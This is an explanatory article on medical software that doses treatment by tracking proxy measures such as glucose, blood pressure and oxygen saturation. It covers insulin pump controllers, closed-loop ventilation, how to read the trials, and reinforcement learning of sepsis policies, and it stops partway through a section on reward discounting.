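# Safety of AI systems that control medical treatment and optimise proxy health measures

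## What these systems do and what they measure

Some medical software sets or proposes the dose of a treatment based on measurements of the patient. Insulin pumps do this in people's homes. Hospitals use or test similar software for mechanical ventilation, anaesthetics, anaemia drugs and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Almost all of this software keeps a body measurement, such as blood glucose or blood pressure, near a target, but patients accept the treatment to live longer, or to keep their sight or the use of their hands. The safety of such a system therefore depends both on how reliably the software reaches its target and on how much reaching the target helps the patient.

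The Omnipod 5, an insulin pump from the American company Insulet, is a typical case. In diabetes the body makes little or no insulin (type 1) or responds poorly to it (type 2), so glucose builds up in the blood and, over years, damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and arteries. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, a fall in glucose that can bring on confusion, seizures or death within hours. The wearer sticks the pump to the skin, along with a separate sensor that sends it glucose readings. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the pump's software for adults with type 2 diabetes in its *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. According to that review, the software recalculates insulin delivery every five minutes, using current and predicted glucose, to bring glucose towards a target that the wearer sets between 110 and 150 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).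 Insulet has since obtained clearance for a target of 100 mg/dL, as Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears Omnipod 5 Algorithm Updates, Adding 100 mg/dL Target Glucose Option* reports. According to the company's own description, Omnipod's *Simplify Life®*, the software predicts glucose up to 60 minutes ahead.

The pump's software is designed to keep the sensor reading close to a target. The FDA looked at a slower measure, HbA1c, which is the share of haemoglobin in the blood with glucose attached and reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. In SECURE-T2D, the study behind the type 2 clearance, adults used the pump for 13 weeks. The main outcome was the change in HbA1c, which fell from 8.2% to 7.4%. Participants also completed questionnaires on distress and sleep, and one had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia after requesting more insulin than a meal needed. The study was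 far too short to show any change in the blindness, kidney failure and heart attacks that the treatment is meant to prevent.

### Outcomes, biomarkers and proxies

The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group, defines a clinical outcome by how a person feels, functions or survives. Examples include death, stroke and the number of days a patient spends off a ventilator. A biomarker is a measured characteristic, such as glucose, blood pressure or haemoglobin, that indicates normal biology, disease or the response to a treatment. The glossary explicitly says that a biomarker does not measure how a person feels, functions or survives.

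An endpoint is the precisely defined variable that researchers analyse in a trial. A surrogate endpoint replaces a direct measure of the clinical outcome because researchers expect it to predict benefit or harm. The working group grades surrogates by the evidence for that expectation. For a validated surrogate, strong clinical data show that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a good biological or epidemiological rationale but not enough clinical data, and a candidate surrogate is still under evaluation.

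Proxy measure is a wider term than surrogate endpoint. It covers any quantity that a system is built to improve in place of the clinical outcome, such as a biomarker, a risk score or a sum of money. The glucose reading that guides the Omnipod is a proxy measure whether or not the device is in a trial, while HbA1c was a surrogate endpoint in SECURE-T2D. The two are related but not interchangeable, because validation applies to a defined context. Evidence that lower HbA1c predicts fewer complications does not by itself establish that a particular five-minute glucose target is the right one for a system to pursue.

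### Why designers use proxies

A controller, the algorithm that turns measurements into doses, has to detect the effect of one dose before it sets the next, and clinical outcomes come too late for that. *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) describes this delay in sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Fluids and vasopressors can change blood pressure immediately, kidney function after hours or days, and the patient's final outcome weeks later, so only blood pressure responds in time to correct the next dose.

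Proxy measurements are also plentiful. A pump that recalculates every five minutes does so 288 times a day, or about 26,000 times in a 13-week study, at little cost beyond the sensor. Heart attacks and strokes are rare by comparison. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which ran from 1983 to 1993, assigned 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes to intensive or conventional insulin treatment for a mean of 6.5 years. *Vascular memory* recounts that intensive treatment clearly lowered HbA1c (7.4% against 9.0%) and reduced the small-vessel damage that harms the eyes and kidneys. There were so few events in the heart and large arteries that the trial itself showed only a downward trend in them.

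The heart disease results took another decade. *Intensive diabetes treatment and cardiovascular disease in patients with type 1 diabetes* reported that, after a mean of 17 years, there had been 46 cardiovascular events in the former intensive group and 98 in the conventional group, a 42% reduction in risk. That is roughly one event for every 170 years of patient follow-up. At that rate, the expected number of events in a 13-week study of 300 people is less than one. Older people with type 2 diabetes have more heart disease than this, but not enough for so short a study to measure an effect on it.

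This history is the best argument for glucose as a proxy, since lower glucose came with fewer complications. It also explains why trials of automated insulin rarely measure more than glucose. Their other usual endpoint is time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between two set limits, commonly 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review of randomised trials in children and adolescents, found gains of about 9 to 12 percentage points in time in range and listed long-term outcomes as a priority for future trials. Manufacturers use the same measure in their marketing. When MiniMed (2026) announced clearance of a new pump in November, its chief executive spoke of "the health outcomes they deserve", but the results in the announcement were times in range of up to 80%.

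### How much the software does alone

A glucose display and an automatic pump can use the same proxy but do very different things with it. A 2017 technical report on medical electrical equipment, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, divides the work into functions. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists these as generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. As these functions pass from the person to the machine, the system moves through four levels of autonomy: information, recommendation, action under supervision, and action alone.

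An information-only system takes measurements, and a person does everything else. A continuous glucose monitor is one example, and its proxy health measure is glucose. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025) gave a monitor to every participant, including the comparison group, who kept taking insulin by their previous method.

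Software that recommends a treatment, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects, is usually called decision support. One example is the Omnipod's meal-dose calculator, which again uses glucose as the proxy. Another is the AI Clinician, a research system for sepsis that learned from records of earlier patients and proposes doses of fluid and vasopressor to intensive care doctors. Festor and colleagues, who include its developers, point out that the designers of such a system must decide how soon after a dose to score it. An early score relies on a proxy such as blood pressure, while a late one can use survival itself, although survival is much more weakly linked to any single dose.

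A closed-loop system measures the patient, computes a change in treatment and delivers it without waiting for anyone's approval. Closed-loop vasopressor systems do this under supervision, using arterial pressure as the proxy. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians adjusting the drug by hand typically take more than two minutes to respond to a fall in pressure. The more elaborate controllers update the infusion at intervals between one second and one minute, while a clinician watches and can take over. In studies of major surgery and critical care, patients had low pressure less than 2% of the time under such controllers, compared with 12 to 26% under manual control. These results show better control of the proxy, but do not establish that patients were healthier.

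A system acts alone when nobody is watching it from moment to moment. An insulin pump does this while its wearer sleeps, and adaptive deep brain stimulation does it all day. To treat Parkinson's disease, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to a small region deep in the brain. The adaptive version raises or lowers the current according to the strength of the beta rhythm, which is electrical activity at 13 to 35 cycles per second. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025) describes eight patients who rated their symptoms at home during two weeks each of continuous and adaptive stimulation. Overall well-being improved with the adaptive mode, and six of the eight chose to keep it. The patients knew which mode they were using, so expectation may account for some of the improvement. The study shows that researchers can judge a system by how patients feel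 even when the controller works from a proxy.

Festor and colleagues use a similar scale, numbered from 0 to 4. Level 0 is care without AI, level 1 is recommendation and level 2 is supervised action. Systems that act alone are at level 3 if there is a human backup and level 4 if there is not. In 2021 they thought level 4 unrealistic for drug dosing. The Omnipod fits level 3 in its automatic mode. The FDA warns against its use by people who cannot see or hear well enough to recognise the alarms, so the wearer is the backup. A device can be at several levels at once. For example, the Omnipod adjusts background insulin automatically but leaves the wearer to request the dose for a meal.

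Festor and colleagues stress that risk depends on the task and the setting, so a higher level of autonomy does not always mean greater danger. They compare a robot mower that misses some grass with a car that leaves its lane. In medicine, a bad recommendation for a patient in shock may do more harm than an unsupervised device making small corrections to a stable patient's treatment.

### Treatments and their proxies

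The distance between proxy and outcome varies a good deal from one treatment to another.

| Treatment | Proxy measure | Intended clinical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Blood glucose | Preserved sight and kidney function, fewer heart attacks, no severe hypoglycaemia |
| Mechanical ventilation | Oxygen saturation of the blood | Survival and an early return to unaided breathing |
| Vasopressors | Arterial pressure | Survival without damage to brain, heart or kidneys |
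| Anaemia drugs | Haemoglobin | Less fatigue and longer life, without strokes |
| Anaesthetics | An index computed from brain waves | No awareness during surgery and a safe recovery |
| Deep brain stimulation | Strength of the beta rhythm | Easier movement and better daily functioning |

In deep brain stimulation, the link between the proxy and the patient's health is fairly close. *The modulatory effect of adaptive deep brain stimulation on beta bursts* (Tinkhauser, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2017) notes that raised beta activity correlates with the severity of the patient's impairment. Patients can also report whether movement has become easier. In ventilation, a single measure has proved insufficient. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) traces how designers began with the exchange of oxygen and carbon dioxide and later turned to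 preventing the lung injury that ventilators cause. A patient can have good oxygen saturation despite that injury, so a controller that relies on saturation alone cannot detect it.

### How to read the trials

To find out whether a treatment caused an improvement, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. A randomised trial does this by assigning patients to treatments at random, so that any differences between the groups at the start are due to chance. Kudva and colleagues randomly assigned 319 adults with type 2 diabetes, in a 2:1 ratio, to automated insulin delivery or to continuing with their existing method. After 13 weeks, HbA1c had fallen by 0.9 percentage points in the automated group and by 0.3 points in the comparison group, which had glucose monitors and attention from a research team but no automated dosing. The adjusted difference of 0.6 points estimates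 the further reduction due to automation.

SECURE-T2D had no comparison group, so some of its 0.8-point fall in HbA1c might have happened without the pump. Participants who began with HbA1c of 9% or more improved most, from a mean of 10.1% to 8.1%. The pump may well help such people most, but patients selected for an extreme reading also tend to have a less extreme one next time, whatever the treatment. Kudva and colleagues tested a different pump, so subtracting their 0.3 points from the Omnipod result would give only a rough estimate of the Omnipod's effect.

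A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved an estimate. For the 0.6-point difference, the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 0.8. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average effect. Larger trials give narrower intervals. When the interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect, though they may be equally compatible with a useful benefit or a serious harm. For events such as deaths, researchers often report a ratio of risks instead, where 1 means no effect.

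The confidence interval accounts only for chance. In SECURE-T2D it was 0.7 to 1.0, slightly narrower than in the randomised trial, but that study provides weaker evidence of the pump's own effect.

Confounding is a distortion that arises when whatever led doctors to choose a treatment also affects the outcome. It matters most where no randomised trial exists, as with eye disease in users of automated insulin. Rapid improvement in glucose can temporarily worsen diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. *Worsening of diabetic retinopathy with initiation of an automated insulin delivery system* (Nesemann, Dove and colleagues, 2026) describes a man who began using an automated system. Over the next six months, his HbA1c fell from about 11% to 8% and he developed an advanced form of retinopathy in both eyes. He had had diabetes since the age of six and already had retinopathy,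 so his eyes might have deteriorated anyway.

Comparisons between groups of patients provide only weak evidence on whether closed-loop insulin worsens retinopathy. In *Early Worsening of Diabetic Retinopathy Following Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop/Automated Insulin Delivery*, Anson, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) found eight studies with 1,487 participants, none of them randomised. In one, Barquiel and colleagues compared 30 people on a closed-loop pump with 30 on injections. At the start, half of those on injections had proliferative retinopathy, the advanced form, compared with a fifth of the pump users. A later difference between the groups could therefore reflect the pump or this initial difference in eye disease. Statistical adjustment can correct for such imbalances only if researchers have recorded them. Across the three studies with a comparison group, the risk ratio for worsening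 ranged from 0.32, which would mean a 68% lower risk with the pump, to 1.51, which would mean a 51% higher risk. Anson and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low and found no randomised trial of closed-loop insulin with eye disease as a prespecified endpoint.

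## How a controller holds a body measure at its target

Automated insulin systems work by feedback: the controller uses each new glucose reading to correct for the dose it gave after the last one. Feedback works best when a system responds quickly and predictably, but glucose responds to insulin slowly and unpredictably. Insulin from a pump enters the blood slowly from under the skin, acts for hours, and can't be removed once delivered. Much of an insulin controller's design is meant to cope with that delay.

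### One cycle of an insulin pump

Manufacturers keep the details of their algorithms private, as *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity* notes, so the fullest descriptions come from universities. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* (Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller from Harvard University. People with type 1 diabetes had used an earlier version in clinical trials. The controller repeats the same steps every five minutes.

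1. A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading. Single readings are noisy, so the software blends each one with the value it had predicted.
2. The software estimates how much insulin is still active, a quantity that clinicians call insulin on board. It takes the record of recent doses and applies a curve for how fast insulin wears off. If a dose of four units faded in a straight line over four hours, three units would still be active after one hour. Real curves bend, but the bookkeeping is the same.
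3. A mathematical model of the patient forecasts glucose over the next 45 minutes.
4. The software searches for the series of five doses, covering the next 25 minutes, that scores best on a formula combining the forecast glucose with the insulin used. No dose can be negative, and an upper limit depends partly on the active insulin.
5. The pump delivers the first of the five doses.
6. When the next reading arrives, the software discards the other four and plans again.

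Replanning lets a crude model work. This controller's forecast uses little more than three successive glucose values and the insulin dose, and it cannot account for a brisk walk in advance. An error in one forecast affects only one small dose before a new reading begins to correct it.

Meals are harder, because glucose from food rises faster than insulin from a pump can act. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reported in October that automated systems still rely on their users to announce meals and exercise. For an announced meal, Naik, Manzoni and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System*, give the standard formula:

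dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − active insulin

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is the fall in glucose that one unit produces. Doctors adjust both for each patient. Suppose a person with a ratio of 10 and a correction factor of 40 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. Their glucose is 200 mg/dL, their target is 120, and one unit of insulin is still active. The formula gives 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. If the person has misjudged the meal, the controller has to correct for the error in its five-minute cycle.

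### Two control formulas

The simpler of the two main designs is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. *A Wearable, Dual Closed‐loop Insulin Delivery System for Precision Diabetes Management* gives the formula for insulin, which in slightly different notation is:

insulin = K₁ (G − T) + K₂ ∫ (G − T) dt + K₃ dG/dt

Here G is the current glucose, T is the target, and the three K values are constants that designers tune. The first term grows with the current distance from the target. The second adds up that distance over time, so a small excess that persists for hours eventually brings more insulin. The third depends on how fast glucose is changing. For a person at 180 mg/dL whose glucose is falling fast, the first term is positive and the third is negative, and the constants determine whether the pump delivers insulin faster or slower.

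*Diabetes Technology* points out that PID control is purely reactive. After a large meal, the second term can keep growing before earlier insulin takes effect, and the patient may end up with too much insulin. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes a common remedy, which reduces the dose according to the estimated level of insulin already in the blood.

Model predictive control, the method in the Harvard system, deals with the delay directly by forecasting it. Naik and colleagues, at the University of Bern, use a typical cost function:

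J = Q Σ (yₖ − r)² + R Σ (uₖ − uₖ₋₁)²

The first sum adds up the squared difference between predicted glucose yₖ and the target r at each future step k. Squaring makes a miss of 40 mg/dL count four times as much as a miss of 20. The second sum adds up the squared change from each dose uₖ₋₁ to the next, which discourages abrupt swings. The weights Q and R set how much each sum counts, and the software looks for the series of doses that makes J smallest. Because the forecast accounts for insulin that has yet to act, the controller can cut delivery while glucose is still high.

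The result depends on the quality of the model. According to Naik and colleagues, existing designs treat the body's response to insulin as a straight-line relationship, or approximate it with one, to keep the computation manageable. Their controller recalculates that approximation at every step. They tested it on ten simulated adults, whose glucose was in the target range 92% of the time when every setting was correct. In nine scenarios with errors, such as a background insulin rate 25% too high or too low, the average was between 75% and 93%. They call this a proof of concept, and no patient had used the system.

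Another design, described in *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, is the fuzzy logic controller, which applies rules modelled on the reasoning of experienced diabetes clinicians. A neural network can also serve as the controller. In a trial at the University of Virginia, 15 adults spent 20 hours on a neural-network controller and 20 hours on an advanced conventional one. UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that their time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the conventional controller, and that the network needed about a sixth of the computation. Neural networks appeal to pump makers because they can run on a cheaper chip and learn from many users. The trial was too small and short to show how such a network behaves in rare situations.

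The predictive method also suits drugs that act far more slowly than insulin. Epoetin (EPO) treats the anaemia of kidney failure by stimulating the production of red blood cells, but the cells spend about two weeks in the bone marrow, where no blood test can detect them. Rogg, Fuertinger and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal EPO dosing in hemodialysis patients*, built a controller that forecasts haemoglobin over this delay. In simulations it coped with bleeding, missed doses and dosing errors, and it controlled haemoglobin appropriately even when the dose changed only once a month. The simulations assumed perfect haemoglobin measurements, a correct model of each patient, and a pump delivering EPO continuously, which clinics do not use.

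### One dosing step with numbers

A full predictive controller compares many possible series of doses, which is too much to do by hand. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* describes a decision-support algorithm that applies the same idea to one dose. Two hours after a meal, if glucose is above 180 mg/dL, the software scores a list of possible correction doses and suggests the one with the lowest cost:

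J = (forecast glucose − 120)² + 10 × dose²

The penalty here depends on the size of the dose, which equals the change in dose if the previous correction was zero.

Suppose that the sensor reads 230 mg/dL, one unit of earlier insulin is still active, and each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. With no further insulin, and no other influence on glucose, the forecast is 190. (The published algorithm obtains its forecast from a neural network, but subtraction will do here.)

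| Extra dose (units) | Forecast (mg/dL) | Squared distance from 120 | Dose penalty | Total cost J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | 4,900 | 0 | 4,900 |
| 1 | 150 | 900 | 10 | 910 |
| 1.5 | 130 | 100 | 22.5 | 122.5 |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 2.5 | 90 | 900 | 62.5 | 962.5 |

The software suggests 1.5 units because doses of 1.5 and 2 units miss the target by the same amount, and the penalty favours the smaller one. If the software had ignored the active unit, it would have started from 230 and suggested 2.5 units, which would have taken the patient down to 90.

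Changing the settings changes the best dose for the same patient with the same reading. With a target of 110, the best dose is 2 units. With the original target and a penalty weight of 1,000 instead of 10, it is 1 unit, and the patient stays at about 150. No sensor can supply the right target or weight, because both depend on how much risk of low glucose a patient should accept to avoid high glucose.

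### Targets and weights as medical judgements

Low glucose is a more immediate danger than high glucose. Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016), in *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, add that a pump with only insulin can lower glucose but cannot raise it. Scoring glucose by its squared distance from the target does not account for either problem. With a target of 120 mg/dL, 70 and 170 score as equally bad, although 70 is on the edge of hypoglycaemia and 170 is within the usual range.

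Designers therefore build the asymmetry in, but their methods differ widely. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control and System Identification for a Dual-hormone Artificial Pancreas* (2022) describes a system that can also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. When it computes insulin, it applies a weight of 1,000,000 to glucose below 81 mg/dL and a weight of 50 to glucose above 180. The Harvard controller instead weights changes in insulin, using 6,500 for going above the patient's usual background rate and 100 for going below it, so it penalises an increase 65 times as heavily as a reduction of the same size. Weights from different controllers are not comparable, because they multiply different quantities. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, which also gives low glucose the larger weight, calls such terms "algorithmic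 penalties rather than clinical guarantees".

Designers disagree about how tightly to control glucose overnight. *Model Predictive Control (MPC) of an Artificial Pancreas with Data-Driven Learning* (2023) uses a target of 110 mg/dL by day and 125 from 10 pm to 5 am, to reduce dangerous lows during sleep. Control-IQ, a commercial system that came out of research at the University of Virginia, instead tightens control overnight so that users wake with near-normal glucose, and has a separate module to prevent hypoglycaemia. UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas system better controls blood glucose levels than current technology* reports a six-month randomised trial of Control-IQ in 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Users gained 2.6 hours a day in range, while the comparison group did not improve, and nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. The tighter night-time setting was evidently tolerable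 with the safety module, which is some evidence against the higher overnight target, but only for controllers that have such a module.

A designer can also replace the single target with a zone. *Physiological Closed-Loop Control (PCLC) Systems* (2019) explains that the controller then accepts any value inside the zone, which avoids needless corrections. The standard Harvard controller uses a daytime glucose zone of 90 to 120 mg/dL. In pregnancy, high glucose endangers the baby as well as the mother, and guidelines set a target range of 63 to 140 mg/dL, compared with 70 to 180 for other adults. Ozaslan and colleagues lowered the controller's zone to 80 to 110 for pregnancy and made the meal and correction doses more aggressive. They found these settings by trial and error, guided by clinical knowledge.

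Across 13 simulated scenarios, the average time in the pregnancy range rose from 70.6% to 80.8%. In the scenario designed to provoke low glucose, the time below 63 mg/dL also rose, from 3.95% to 6.78%, which exceeds the guideline limit of less than 4%. The engineers had decided beforehand to accept weaker results under such extreme conditions. Obstetricians and their patients should judge whether that trade-off is right. Very tight control also carries a risk, since studies have linked glucose below about 80 to 90 mg/dL with restricted growth of the fetus.

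### A ventilator with two feedback loops

Mechanical ventilation has to control two gases at once. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, uses one controller to remove carbon dioxide and another to supply oxygen. Arnal, Garnero and colleagues describe how it works in *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients* (2013). Staff enter the patient's sex and height, which give a predicted body weight, and select a clinical condition. One sensor then measures carbon dioxide at the end of each breath out, and another measures blood oxygen saturation through the skin.

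The carbon dioxide controller adjusts the minute volume, the amount of air the patient breathes in a minute. The ventilator increases this volume if exhaled carbon dioxide is above the target range and reduces it if carbon dioxide is below. Different combinations of breath size and breathing rate can give the same minute volume, so eight litres could be 16 breaths of 500 millilitres or 20 of 400. Large breaths can overstretch the lungs, while with small ones a larger share of the air reaches only the windpipe and its branches, where no gas exchange takes place. According to The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a review of a trial of the system, the software uses published formulas to find the combination that requires the least work of breathing. Once patients start to breathe for themselves, the controller aims for a target breathing rate instead of a carbon dioxide level.

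The oxygen controller can adjust two settings, the fraction of oxygen in the air supply and the positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP). PEEP is the pressure that remains in the lungs after a breath out and keeps the air sacs from collapsing.

The targets depend on the condition that staff select. For a patient with normal lungs, The Bottom Line lists preset targets of 35 to 45 mmHg for exhaled carbon dioxide and 92 to 96% for oxygen saturation. After a brain injury, the targets are about 35 mmHg and 95 to 99%. Excess carbon dioxide widens the brain's blood vessels, which can raise the pressure inside the skull, and injured brain tissue tolerates a lack of oxygen poorly. Some people with chronic lung disease have adapted to years of high carbon dioxide, so their preset carbon dioxide target is 45 to 55 mmHg.

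In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation that stiffens the lungs, the preset allows a saturation of 88 to 94%. Reaching a higher saturation would take more oxygen or pressure, and both can injure the lungs further. The preset raises the usual minute volume by about a fifth and uses a PEEP range of 8 to 16 cmH₂O, compared with about 5 for normal lungs. For brain injury or chronically high carbon dioxide, staff set PEEP by hand. Clinicians can override any preset.

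Arnal and colleagues, one of whom worked for Hamilton Medical, followed 100 patients on the system. Among those who were not breathing for themselves, the median breath was 7.5 millilitres per kilogram of predicted weight in ARDS, 8.1 with normal lungs and 9.9 in chronic obstructive lung disease. The software therefore produced different settings for different lungs, as its designers intended. Full automation ran for 95% of the ventilation time, and the team recorded no safety incidents. Thirty-one patients died in intensive care, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether automation affected that number.

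Exhaled carbon dioxide is a proxy for carbon dioxide in the blood, and in damaged lungs the two can differ. In two of the 100 patients, the difference grew so large that their blood became severely acidic, and staff had to turn off the carbon dioxide controller. The protocol in *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II* shifts the target when a blood test shows a difference of 5 mmHg or more.

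The clearest benefit of automated ventilation so far is less work for staff. *In neuro critical care, capnia can be optimally controlled* reports a crossover study in which 11 patients with brain injuries had two hours of standard ventilation and two hours of INTELLiVENT-ASV, an automated mode. Median carbon dioxide in the blood was 36 mmHg in both periods, but staff made 22 manual adjustments with standard ventilation and two with the automated mode. The much larger ACTiVE trial found no increase in the days patients spent alive and off the ventilator.

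### Trials that measured the proxy itself

A trial with glucose or HbA1c as its main endpoint is a fair test of the engineering, because patients eat irregular meals, fall ill and forget doses, which simulators reproduce poorly. In the largest such trial in type 2 diabetes, by Kudva and colleagues, automation improved both HbA1c and time in range. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% in the automated group and from 51% to 52% in the comparison group. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Tandem Diabetes Care, which makes the pump, paid for the trial.

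HbA1c and time in range have different weaknesses. HbA1c comes from a blood test, so a faulty glucose sensor cannot distort it directly. Time in range usually comes from the same kind of sensor that guides the pump, so a sensor error could affect both the treatment and the score. Time in range also counts readings of 185 and 350 mg/dL equally as out of range, although a controller that squares the distance from its target gives 350 far more weight.

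Neither endpoint measures what happens to the rest of the patient. Kitsios and Trakatelli (2026) note in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* that participants in the automated group gained an average of 2.4 kg, compared with 0.9 kg in the other group. Higher insulin doses do not explain the gain, since the automated group's average daily dose fell from 95 units to 87. The investigators suggested that patients were losing less sugar in their urine or eating more. Weight matters in type 2 diabetes, but the cost functions described above do not include it. Most of the questionnaires on how patients felt showed no difference between the groups. Sarah Post, a physician at Harvard Medical School, called the improvement in glucose impressive but noted that the trial did not include clinical outcomes.

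In another trial in the same review, glucose control improved but patients' experience worsened. Researchers in Cambridge gave 28 adults with type 2 diabetes eight weeks on a fully automated system and eight weeks on their usual insulin, in random order. Participants' glucose was in the target range 66% of the time with automation and 32% without. Time in hypoglycaemia did not differ significantly, yet participants worried about hypoglycaemia more while using the automated system.

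US regulators have cleared three systems for type 2 diabetes based on this evidence, and Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, expects that a fourth may follow.

Software that only advises on doses has produced similar results. A 2026 trial at the University of Virginia tested an algorithm that reviews two weeks of sensor data and recommends a change in insulin dose once a week. UVA Center for Diabetes Technology's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 30 people took part for 16 weeks. Time in range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm, and from 50.2% to 55.3% among people who checked their own blood sugar and adjusted their own doses. The gap is large for such a small trial. But the first group received both a continuous monitor and the algorithm, so the trial cannot show how much of the gap came from the advice and how much from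 seeing one's glucose all day. Novo Nordisk, which makes the insulin that participants used, funded the work.

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) reports a trial of the iNCDSS, a decision-support system for hospital wards, against a stronger comparison group, senior diabetes specialists. Researchers randomly assigned 149 inpatients with type 2 diabetes to five days of insulin doses from the software or from the specialists. Time in range was 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the specialists. The trial was designed to test noninferiority, meaning whether the software was worse than the specialists by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 6 percentage points, or almost an hour and a half a day. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better, so the software met the noninferiority criterion.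 The result supports using the software where specialists are scarce, at least for controlling glucose over a few days, but does not show that it is better than specialists.

The AIDING trial, which reported in June 2026, tested a closed-loop insulin system on general hospital wards. Participants had type 1 or type 2 diabetes that was difficult to control, and some had advanced kidney disease or were taking steroids, which raise glucose. Half were to receive an Omnipod 5 insulin pump with an initial target of 120 mg/dL, and half were to receive several injections a day. All were to have a continuous glucose monitor. ADA Meeting News' *Automated insulin delivery demonstrates efficacy in glycemic management in the hospital* (2026) reports that glucose was in range 67.7% of the time with the pump and 40.8% with injections, a difference of more than six hours a day. Average glucose was 164 mg/dL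 with the pump and 198 mg/dL with injections, and the number of hypoglycaemic events was similar.

Some of that difference may be due to the people involved. The research team chose the insulin regimens for the pump group, while the patients' ordinary doctors and hospital diabetes consultants chose them for the others, and everyone knew who had which treatment. The statistical plan, *Automated Insulin Delivery for Inpatients with Dysglycemia (AIDING) Randomized Controlled Trial*, set follow-up to end after ten days or at discharge, whichever came first. Hospitals want better glucose control mainly because they hope it will lead to fewer infections, shorter stays and fewer deaths, but a trial this short, with time in range as its main endpoint, does not test for those benefits. Trials in intensive care units have already tested for them using tighter glucose targets, and were large enough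 to compare deaths.

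## How treatment policies are learned from patient records

An insulin controller needs a target and a model of how the patient will respond to a dose, but doctors haven't agreed on either for sepsis. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) list questions that decades of research have not answered, such as how much fluid a patient needs, when to start a vasopressor and which measurements to aim for. They built the AI Clinician, first published in 2018, to look for answers in hospital records.

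Researchers use reinforcement learning, which searches for the treatment policy with the highest total reward over time. A program that learns chess this way can lose millions of games as it improves. Researchers cannot let software experiment like that on people with sepsis, so it has to learn from records of the doses that doctors gave. The designers also have to write the reward function, and the learned policy depends heavily on what they put in it.

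### States, actions and rewards

*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) sets out the basic concepts. A state describes the patient at one moment, an action is a treatment the system can choose, and a reward is a numerical score for what follows.

The AI Clinician divides each patient's record into four-hour steps and assigns the patient at each step to one of 750 states, based on measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. Its 25 possible actions combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressor. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar grid, in which the lowest level means no drug and each of the others covers a quarter of the doses that doctors gave. The AI Clinician's reward comes only at the end, and depends on whether the patient survived for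 90 days.

The states and actions form 18,750 pairs. For each pair with enough examples, the records show how often patients moved to each of the other states, left hospital or died. Komorowski and colleagues used these frequencies to simulate 2.5 million patient histories under doctors' usual doses. In the simulation, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in the real data. This match shows that the model reproduces the results of ordinary care, but it does not show that the model can predict what happens at doses doctors rarely chose.

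The calculation also relies on the Markov assumption that a patient's future depends only on the present state and the treatment given, not on how the patient got there. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) warn in *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, that this can hide important differences. Two patients may have the same blood pressure and lactate, although one is recovering on the right antibiotic and the other is getting worse on the wrong one. If the state leaves out trends and earlier treatment, the software will recommend the same dose for both.

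### The value of a dose

Because the effects of a dose are delayed, the software has to add up rewards over time. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes each reward count for less the further away it is:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward 24 steps away keeps 79% of its face value. With γ at 0.5, it is worth practically nothing.

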